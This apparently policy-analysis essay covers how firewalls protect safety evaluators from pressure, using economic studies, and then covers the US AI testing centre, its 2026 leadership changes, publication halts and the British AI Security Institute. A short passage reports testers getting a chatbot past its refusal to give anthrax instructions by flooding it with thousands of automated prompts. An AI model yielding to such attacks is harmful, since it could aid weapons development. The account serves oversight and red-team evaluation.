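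The evaluator can still credibly report a rough category, but nothing more precise. He reports only whether the danger is below or above 30, and the head sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. An evaluator who finds a danger of exactly 30 would like restrictions of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If he finds a lower danger he prefers 15, and if he finds a higher one he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie about the category.

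The number of usable categories depends on how far apart the two people's aims are. In the standard version of the example, each person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their preferred result. The maximum number of categories is then the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1, where b is the difference in aims as a share of the whole scale. A difference of 1 point allows seven categories, and 10 points allows two. At 25 points or more there is only one category, so the head learns nothing from the report. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that communication can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

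This gives politicians a serious argument for choosing like-minded staff. An appointee who distrusts the agency's toxicologists may learn more from one who shares her views, and a firewall that keeps hostile experts in place may lead her to ignore reports she can't rely on.

But the model assumes that the evaluator can report anything without penalty and that nobody can check the report. If a battery report includes serial numbers, temperature records and a video of the fires, even an agency head who thinks the engineer is overcautious can see that three packs burned. Rules that require evaluators to publish their data and methods therefore also help a suspicious appointee, because they give her grounds to believe the finding.

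The same reasoning applies to what companies tell evaluators. Reiss's point that close ties bring better information is strongest when both sides want the same thing, as when an airline reports a fault it wants to fix. When a company wants approval for a doubtful product, evaluators will learn more by using a legal power to demand its test data than through friendly conversation.

### An invented example with 100 products

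A firewall that stops pressure on evaluators can still let through a larger number of unsafe products if it leaves the evaluators too poorly informed. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 new products are unsafe. Evaluators with good access to the manufacturers catch 18 of the unsafe products (90 per cent) and miss 2. They also wrongly reject 4 of the 80 safe products (5 per cent).

Now suppose superiors, under pressure from companies, reverse half of all adverse findings. They release 9 of the 18 unsafe products the reviewers had caught, so 11 unsafe products reach the market, including the 2 the reviewers missed. They also release 2 of the 4 safe products the reviewers had wrongly rejected.

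A firewall ends the pressure, but it also stops reviewers from talking freely to the manufacturers. They now catch only 70 per cent of the unsafe products, and they wrongly reject 10 per cent of the safe ones because nobody explains odd test results to them.

| Arrangement | Unsafe products sold | Safe products blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Good information, no pressure | 2 | 4 |
| Good information, half of adverse findings reversed | 11 | 2 |
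| Firewall with poorer information | 6 | 8 |

The firewall keeps 5 unsafe products off the market but also blocks 6 additional safe ones. It is worth having if selling an unsafe product does more than 1.2 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That condition seems easy to meet for aircraft or drugs with safe alternatives, but it is harder to meet for the only treatment for a fatal disease.

If only unsafe sales matter, the firewall stops helping when detection falls to 45 per cent, because reviewers then miss 11 unsafe products, as many as get through under pressure without a firewall. More generally, the firewall helps as long as detection behind it is higher than d(1 − r), where d is detection without the firewall and r is the share of adverse findings that superiors reverse. Here d is 0.9 and r is 0.5. If superiors reversed only one adverse finding in ten, the threshold would rise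 to 81 per cent, and a firewall that cut detection to 70 per cent would increase unsafe sales.

It also matters which findings the superiors reverse. If they reversed 80 per cent of the mistaken findings but only 20 per cent of the correct ones, an average of 5.6 unsafe products would be sold and 0.8 safe ones blocked. Both figures are lower than with the firewall, so an agency would lose by shutting out superiors who can tell good findings from bad. Requiring them to put overrides in writing keeps their corrections and should discourage reversals they can't defend.

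No agency publishes r, and it would be hard to calculate because some evaluators soften a finding before anyone asks them to. A contact log might reduce detection less than a ban on contact would. If reviewers still detected 85 per cent of unsafe products and the log stopped the pressure on them, only 3 unsafe products would be sold.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best measurement of how often evaluators report falsely under commercial pressure comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons of the year to take pollution readings and sends a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate. But factories in the ordinary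 system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. For most of them, that was less than the readings should have cost, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to a random half of 473 factories for two years and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. These auditors knew there was a 20 per cent chance that an independent agency would repeat a reading without warning. In the second year, their pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

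Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, often just below it, where a reading attracts little attention. The new arrangement cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

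The experiment is unusually useful because it shows that a change in evaluators' incentives led to less pollution. It can't show which part of the change mattered most, since every factory in the new system got every part. Perhaps the repeat readings caused most of the improvement, in which case the FAA could get much of the benefit by rechecking a random sample of the items that Boeing's own employees approve. Rechecking would be easier for measurements than for judgments. An agency can measure smoke from a chimney twice, but two engineers asked how fast pilots will react to a fault may honestly disagree.

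Another experiment, run alongside this one with the same regulator, measured a drawback of rigid rules. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and three co-authors roughly doubled inspections at half of a sample of 960 factories, but the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on those officials had chosen, and the economists estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Rules that prevent favouritism by taking away officials' discretion can also stop them from using what they know.

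Finance offers a closer comparison with a firewall inside one organisation. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a credit-rating agency where an internal monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The difference in accuracy between the teams predicted later downgrades.

In 2003 ten large American investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and separate their stock analysts from their investment bankers. Some analysts had publicly recommended shares in companies whose business their bank wanted. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay, and the banks had to restrict and supervise contact between the two groups.

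Kadan and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared recommendations before and after the settlement and the rule changes of the same period. After the reforms, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations. Positive recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative. A similar pattern could appear in a safety agency, with reviewers no longer praising weak products but still hesitating to reject them.

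*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compares banks in the settlement with banks subject only to the new industry rules. Bias fell substantially at the settlement banks but persisted at the others. Rules against influence may therefore achieve little without strong enforcement. However, the settlement combined fines, bad publicity and structural changes, so the drop in bias can't be attributed to the wall alone.

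### Inspection teams in the Gulf of Mexico

Evidence about government inspectors comes from the Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department broke up after Deepwater Horizon. The agency usually sent one or two inspectors by helicopter to check an oil or gas platform. Bigger teams might find more faults, but the agency could also have sent them to platforms it already distrusted.

Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2016), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, used the weather to avoid this difficulty. Managers planned each day's inspections before the inspectors left for the airport. If high winds closed one part of the district, the inspectors due to fly there joined colleagues going elsewhere, so platforms in the calm area got extra inspectors for reasons unrelated to their own safety.

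The study covered 2,008 inspections from one Texas district between October 2003 and September 2010. On average, every 100 inspections led to 3.4 orders to stop all production on a platform. One more inspector added 25.2 orders per 100 inspections. The standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 48, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

The increase could arise because inspectors in a group notice more, or because they find it easier to resist pressure. A full stoppage could cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day, and workers reportedly said things like "there goes my bonus" to inspectors. The estimates for warnings and partial stoppages were too imprecise to help decide between the explanations. Either way, an agency could assign two people to its most expensive decisions without reorganising.

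The effect on accidents is unclear. The weather-based estimate is that each extra inspector reduces reported incidents in the following year by 0.12, which can't be taken literally because the average is only 0.11. The margin of error is even larger. Muehlenbachs and colleagues suggest that accidents are too rare for a sample of this size to show an effect, and that the penalties may have been too weak to change how companies behaved.

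An earlier version of the research, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013), also examined familiarity between inspectors and platforms. It studied the closure of the agency's Corpus Christi office in October 2003, after which inspectors based elsewhere took over its platforms. It compared the affected area with the rest of the Gulf, using 21,689 inspections from 2000 to 2006. The average number of earlier visits an inspector had made to the same platform fell by about 0.9. Orders to stop a piece of equipment rose by 0.23 per inspection, compared with an average of 0.37.

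Reported incidents in the following year fell by 0.023 per platform, against an average of 0.058, but injuries and deaths did not change. The drop in incidents is only weakly significant. The paper's conclusion describes it as no clear effect, and the comparison is no longer among the main results in the later version. In the year-by-year estimates, the increase in equipment stoppages is clear only in 2009 and 2010, long after the office closed. Agencies that rotate inspectors have moderate evidence that unfamiliar inspectors are stricter, but only weak evidence that they prevent accidents.

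### Political control and agency performance

Political influence is harder to study by experiment because presidents do not assign appointees to agencies at random. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared the scores that George W. Bush's budget office gave to roughly 600 federal programmes. Programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored several points lower out of 100 for management than those under career chiefs. The budget office worked for the President who had chosen the appointees, so a bias against them seems unlikely.

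Lewis's explanation is mainly about experience, with little role for pressure on findings. Career chiefs had spent longer in their bureaus, which was associated with better scores. Appointees had more education and more varied careers, but these were not associated with better scores. Appointees may also take over programmes that were already in trouble, although Lewis adjusted for many differences. His study gives good reason to put experienced people in charge, but it did not measure safety or count altered reports.

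Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations. They compared how the same career contract officers performed under presidents of their own party and of the other party. Cost overruns on an officer's contracts were about 8 per cent larger, relative to the average overrun, when the president belonged to the other party. For example, an average overrun of 10 per cent of the budget would rise to 10.8 per cent. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu attribute the difference to lower morale.

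The comparison is stronger than Lewis's because it follows the same people through a change of government. The effect is small, though, and replacing experienced officers after every election could easily cost more. It is also unclear how far the result applies to a laboratory. A demoralised contract officer might put less effort into chasing a late supplier. An engineer's politics do not change the temperature at which a battery catches fire, but they might affect how hard the engineer looks for a fault that nobody asked about.

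The Pendleton Act of 1883 began replacing political patronage in the US government with competitive examinations. Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, found that post offices covered by the reform became more productive and made fewer delivery errors, which are an objective measure of mistakes. The improvement was greatest in election years, when staff would otherwise have lost their jobs. Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, found that the customs service had better-qualified recruits and less turnover after the reform, but no clear improvement in the cost of collecting revenue. The act changed recruitment as well as job security, so neither study isolates the effect of protecting people from dismissal.

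### Why famous failures are poor evidence

Menaflex, the 737 MAX and Deepwater Horizon became famous because something went wrong, and investigators found weak separation in each case. Agencies with equally weak separation and no disaster rarely get a public inquiry, so these cases alone can't show that weak separation causes disasters.

Suppose 800 agencies have weak firewalls and 200 have strong ones, and each agency has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in a given decade, whatever its firewall. On average, there will be ten disasters, eight of them at agencies with weak firewalls. Someone who studies only those ten will find a weak firewall in 80 per cent of them, even though firewalls made no difference. To see that, the investigator would also have to count the 792 agencies with weak firewalls and no disaster. This is why Carrigan's comparison of combined regulators with other agencies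 was valuable, whether or not he was right about the offshore service. For the same reason, the study of FDA deadlines counted drugs that stayed on the market as well as those withdrawn.

Investigators also look harder after a disaster. Because the House committee was already investigating Boeing over the 737 MAX, it learned that FAA managers had overruled specialists about lightning protection on the 787. An agency whose regulated products have never killed anyone may have overruled just as many engineers, but nobody is investigating it.

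Selection can also make a good protection look harmful. In the raw offshore data, 7.5 per cent of platforms visited by one inspector had a reported incident in the next year, compared with 14.6 per cent of those visited by three. The agency had probably sent bigger teams to platforms it thought were dangerous, and the extra inspectors surely did not cause the incidents. The weather comparison was meant to solve this problem. Governments may likewise build their strongest firewalls in the most hazardous industries, where accidents will still be more common than elsewhere.

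Even a fair comparison of disaster rates would need a lot of data, because disasters are rare. If an agency has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year and a firewall halves it, researchers would need about 4,700 years of agency records with the firewall, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Fifty agencies in each group would take more than 90 years to produce those records. False findings are far more common. With roughly 40 independent repeat tests in each group, researchers would have the same chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Gujarat, from 29 per cent of readings to about 6. A safety agency could carry out those tests in a few months.

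## The US government's AI testing centre

Governments began testing AI models only a few years ago. In the United States, the main government body that tests models before their release is a small office in the Commerce Department. It is younger than the agencies described so far and has almost none of their firewalls.

The office opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, which helps industry write voluntary standards.

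### How the centre tests models

The centre's main work is pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model before its developer releases it. A developer signs a voluntary agreement and gives the centre access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards in place, a model may refuse to write code for breaking into a bank, and evaluators couldn't tell whether it was able to. The evaluators measure what the model can do, mainly in hacking, biology and chemistry, and share the results with the developer, who decides whether to change anything. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing may be classified.

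The centre also studies how to test. NIST's December 2025 recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, lists projects on whether benchmarks are statistically valid and whether one AI model can reliably mark another's answers. Few methods are settled yet. In the Associated Press's November 2026 account, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) booking a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, so they miss a serious mistake it made along the way. An official who wanted a reassuring result could ask for the older test and leave the report unaltered, much as the battery agency's director could order tests at room temperature.

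Many Chinese developers publish their models' files, so evaluators can download those models without permission. For most leading American models, evaluators need the company's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting of the tests, and that some leading developers had no agreement. Transformer, a news outlet that favours a stronger centre, wrote in its July 2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the evaluators.

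### Budget and staff

Reports of the centre's budget differ because they count different money. Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026, adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, to the same $10 million, which Congress appropriated. It also says the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding. The two comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million and just under $90 million, so the sources roughly agree on that budget.

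Neither figure includes fees from developers, so the centre doesn't have to negotiate its deadlines with them, as the FDA does with the companies that pay for its reviewers. But $15 million is very little to check products that companies spend billions on.

The staff have a good reputation and include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. Hiring from AI companies is hard to avoid because few people elsewhere have built advanced models, but it raises the same doubts as at the FAA.

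### Evaluator and industry liaison

The centre's current mandate, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, makes it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI. The centre is therefore both a technical evaluator and an industry liaison. In the battery example, the engineer who signs the report on the fires would also have to keep the manufacturer willing to send more packs.

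The same mandate requires the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Suppose its evaluators find that an American model gives real help with chemical weapons, and a foreign government proposes to restrict it. The centre would hold the best evidence for the restriction, but would have a duty to argue against it if officials considered it burdensome. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict before 1975.

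Lutnick said that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security for too long, and that the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. A minister can reasonably want an industry to grow, but giving that aim to the people who measure the industry's dangers is a problem. Moving the liaison work to another part of the Commerce Department would only partly solve this problem, because the department exists to promote economic growth and both offices would still answer to its secretary.

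The case for combining the two jobs is stronger here than it was at the FAA. The centre cannot require developers to hand over models, so it depends on their goodwill. Evaluators also need technical help from the company, because a badly configured model can look less capable than it is. If a ban on contact led developers to withdraw, the centre could not detect dangers in their unreleased models.

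Yet the centre's dependence on goodwill also gives developers leverage. A developer that dislikes a finding can end its agreement, and the centre's director would have to explain the loss to a secretary who counts such agreements as a success. Until 2026 developers had little reason to threaten this, because no product needed the centre's approval and a bad result had few consequences. In June the government restricted two models on security grounds, so developers now have more to lose from a bad result.

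### The change of director and the deleted announcement

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House made him leave after four days. The reason is less certain, because it comes from press reports and unnamed officials. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted when it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. The administration was feuding with the company at the time. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

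Burns had a potential conflict of interest, because he would have judged the models of his former employer and its competitors. The usual remedy, as at the FAA, is to bar officials from work involving a former employer for a set time, which is much narrower than dismissal. If the reports are right, the White House objected less to his ties with industry than to his ties with one company it disliked. His successor could conclude that a finding favourable to that company might be risky.

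That successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. On 5 May NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The announcement disappeared from the website later that month, and Transformer reports that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

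That explanation fits the timing. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, and had invited the heads of AI companies, when it abruptly postponed the event. Officials may not have wanted a press release to come out before the President's announcement. Nobody has reported that the agreements were cancelled, and the deleted page contained no test results.

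### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), its official text, gives much of the government's work on AI hacking to security agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well models can attack computers. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

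The order gives NIST's director only a consulting role in designing this process. He is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult when deciding on a particular model, and the order does not mention the centre. The order covers only hacking, and the centre still has its mandate to lead unclassified evaluations, including those in biology and chemistry.

Companies can choose whether to take part. Those that do would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. They would choose those partners together with the government. The order rules out any compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could go unreviewed if their developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. It also found the order unclear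 about who should do the technical work of building the benchmark and with what resources.

The NSA has expertise the centre lacks, and it can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of real attacks. But it will probably also use the models it assesses. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that hopes to use a model's hacking abilities has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, and it may value the same abilities it is supposed to treat as a danger.

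Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects to how little else the public would learn. The order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every company.

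### The halt on publishing assessments

The week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people, reported that administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Asked about the report, a White House spokeswoman praised him and said that the whole administration was working closely together, but did not confirm or deny the instruction.

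The same people described a dispute inside the government. Some officials thought Cairncross was taking over model testing and that the order had given a new group the same work the centre was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing by anybody would slow companies down.

The centre published at least one assessment after the reported instruction, which suggests that the halt was not complete. In late November, the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* had already mentioned that assessment in July. Either the instruction had exceptions or officials made one for this model.

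If the exception is for Chinese models, readers will see the faults of foreign products and little about American ones, even if every published sentence is accurate. One assessment is not enough to establish such a pattern. Leaving tests unpublished also makes the centre's work hard to judge. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for recent models credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with finding none. The centre may have found no weaknesses, or many that nobody was allowed to mention.

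The halt was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order. They finished the testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but the government did not release that either. In November, Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped.

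### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Also in June, the Commerce Department cited national security in making Anthropic suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns.

The centre is part of the department that issued the order, and it seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Sacks and several business leaders. Much of the detail comes from earlier press reports of private discussions, so the public can be sure of the restrictions and Lutnick's explanation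 but not of who persuaded whom.

Fall's part in the affair shows how combining the roles of evaluator and liaison can create a conflict of interest. He reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. He was then behind the talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, according to a *Politico* report cited by Financial Express. A technical expert is useful in such talks because the company can explain a fix to someone who understands it. But Fall was responsible both for establishing how dangerous the models were and for reaching a settlement with their maker. If he had concluded that the fix had failed, he would have set back his own negotiation.

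The government published no assessment with either decision, so the public cannot tell whether Lutnick followed the centre's findings or overrode them. The EPA's soot reviews do show whether officials followed the technical findings.

Five Democratic senators complained about this in August, mainly on commercial grounds. Their letter called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. OpenAI had also limited its newest model after talks with the administration, and the senators feared that secrecy would hurt American companies because customers worried about sudden restrictions might turn to Chinese models. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators later asked officials about industry's influence on the unreleased framework, out of concern that secrecy might be helping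 American companies.

### The vacancy, the new name and the Super Intelligence Force

Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, so his resignation should not be read as evidence of political pressure. According to Straight Arrow News, he was the third head of the centre to leave in about a year. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, took over temporarily and was still doing both jobs in November, so the centre had no full-time chief to defend its work. Earlier in July the White House had started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws. NDTV noted that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not the centre.

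The new name followed Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) describes the order. The renaming did not materially change the centre's work. Its six official duties are nearly identical to those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and it remains industry's primary point of contact. The 2025 renaming, which removed "safety" and came with a new mandate, mattered much more.

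On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to the President and Wiles, and Sacks is an outside participant. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, relying on press reports of the group's charter, lists as vice chairs the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology official and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

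The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches to the government. These are proper questions for political leaders, and a body that answers to the President is a reasonable place to discuss them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

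Trump also gave the Force the task of talking to AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The centre kept its own liaison role, so the companies now have two official contacts, one of which also tests their products. Moving the liaison work to the Force would have left the centre to focus on testing.

### Staff reporting to the White House

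On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, carried a Reuters summary of the story. The three, whose names have not been made public, would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. An unnamed White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

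A senior Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with the department. That would have been around April, the month Burns left. If this is true, the June instruction to stop publishing came from someone whom Lutnick had already invited to help run the centre, so it would be misleading to describe it as an outsider breaching a firewall.

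The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November. Two former government officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from outside advisers.

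The claim of a closer link with the White House is fairly credible because two news organisations found sources for it. Their reports do not establish whether the three officials have moved or whether the arrangement extends to the people who run the tests. The later account uses the word "informally", which matters because an informal request may leave no record except the memories of the people involved, whereas a formal transfer produces an order that a court or an auditor can read. Associated Press calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but no law currently guarantees its independence or existence, and bills to change this have not passed.

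The arrangement soon lost one of its two supervisors. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cairncross was leaving and that the Pentagon's chief information officer would replace him. A person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross could not do the job effectively.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports dates for the companies to hire external auditors and adopt internal controls. The reported schedule includes no role for the centre.

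### The barriers that were missing

Almost every event of 2026 exposed a gap that firewalls cover elsewhere. The table lists these gaps and what a firewall could have required. General civil-service and scientific integrity rules may still protect the centre's staff, but no published account mentions anyone using them.

| Event in 2026 | Missing barrier | What it could have required |
|---|---|---|
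| Removal of Burns, April | Job protection | A stated reason that someone outside the White House could check |
| Deletion of the announcement, May | Publication rule | A public note on who removed the page and why |
| The NSA's new role, June | Structural separation | A judge of the danger who has no plans to use the model |
| Halt on assessments, June | Publication rule | An end date, and written reasons for each report withheld |
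| Restrictions on Mythos and Fable, June | Separation of finding from decision | A signed assessment, at least in summary, beside Lutnick's decision |
| Fall's talks with Anthropic, June | Separation of evaluator and liaison | A different official to negotiate, and a log of the talks |
| Vacancy since July | Job protection | A fixed term and a deadline for choosing a successor |
| Creation of the Force, October | Contact rule | A written channel for its requests to evaluators |
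| Reporting to the White House, October and November | Contact rule | A record of every instruction about a test or its result |

The renaming is left out because it did not affect any evaluator or finding. Fall's resignation is included only because a long vacancy followed it.

### Muted findings, or a better hearing

Critics quoted by Associated Press fear that officials will alter or suppress the centre's findings, either for political reasons or to please the AI industry. They have grounds for concern, because White House officials reportedly removed a director over his former employer, had a web page deleted, stopped the public assessments and then asked for direct reports. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center also argues that treating model safety as a national security matter draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. For example, a model's discrimination against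 loan applicants would not interest the NSA, and such problems are no longer prominent in the centre's mandate.

But nobody has reported that an official changed a test result. In July two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing as before. The documented interference concerns who leads the centre and what the public may read. That still matters, because a developer has less reason to fear a finding that will stay private.

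The administration has a real security argument. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of hospital system would warn hospitals but also show criminals which model to use. A short pause was defensible in June because the models in question had unusually strong hacking skills and agencies were still designing a system to handle them. Those reasons do much less to explain why the pause reportedly continued into November, or why the centre could not publish scores and general conclusions without the dangerous details.

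Closeness to the White House might also bring the centre influence and money. The centre seems to have had little influence on the June restrictions, even though it sat in the responsible department and had tested the technology. An adviser who worked near Wiles might have had more. Crawford and Sobel's model also supports this argument, because in it political leaders learn more from experts whose aims they share. The centre gets only $10 million a year, and a powerful patron could help it get much more.

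The benefits are so far only hoped for. None of the reports since October describes extra money, and Cairncross's departure shows how quickly the centre can lose a patron. The centre could also have influence without informal reporting by the people who run the tests. Its director could brief the White House every morning while the evaluators' report went into a file that nobody at the White House could edit. Supporters want closeness because it would give the centre access to decisions, while critics mainly fear control over its findings, so an arrangement that provided access without that control would address much of both sides' concern.

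Some developers took the centre's side in the June dispute. OpenAI talked to officials about the importance of preserving the centre's power and published a policy plan that would give it more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, praised the centre's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI has seen the evaluators' work first-hand, so its support is good evidence that they are competent, but weaker evidence that they are demanding. Hindustan Times reported that companies might change their release plans if they feared that national-security officials would slow them down, and a familiar civilian office that cannot block a product is an attractive alternative.

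Better evidence may come from Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties with industry (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A committee could ask for the unpublished assessments, in a closed session if necessary, and compare their dates and contents with what the government told the public. It could also ask the evaluators whether anyone requested a different test, though they would need some assurance that they would keep their jobs if they answered.

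## AI testing and standards bodies in Britain and Europe, and private auditors

Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office both assess advanced AI models. The British institute has far more money than the American centre, and the European office has far more legal power. Both are part of governments that also want the AI industry to grow.

| | AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
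|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the head | The civil service, normally by open competition | The European Commission |
| Who pays | British taxpayers | The EU budget |
| Who grants access to models | Developers, voluntarily | Developers, whom the Commission can fine for refusing |
| Who decides what to publish | The institute, as part of the government | The Commission |
| Who also promotes the industry | The ministers above it | The office itself |

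### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government created the institute in 2023. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* report republished by *The Indian Express*, describes four of the institute's testers trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused until they sent it thousands of automated prompts. The testers pass such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

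The government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million. Developers pay no fees for the tests, but techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a separate new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. The government is contributing £165 million. Ministers may find it harder to confront two companies that provide so much of the programme's resources.

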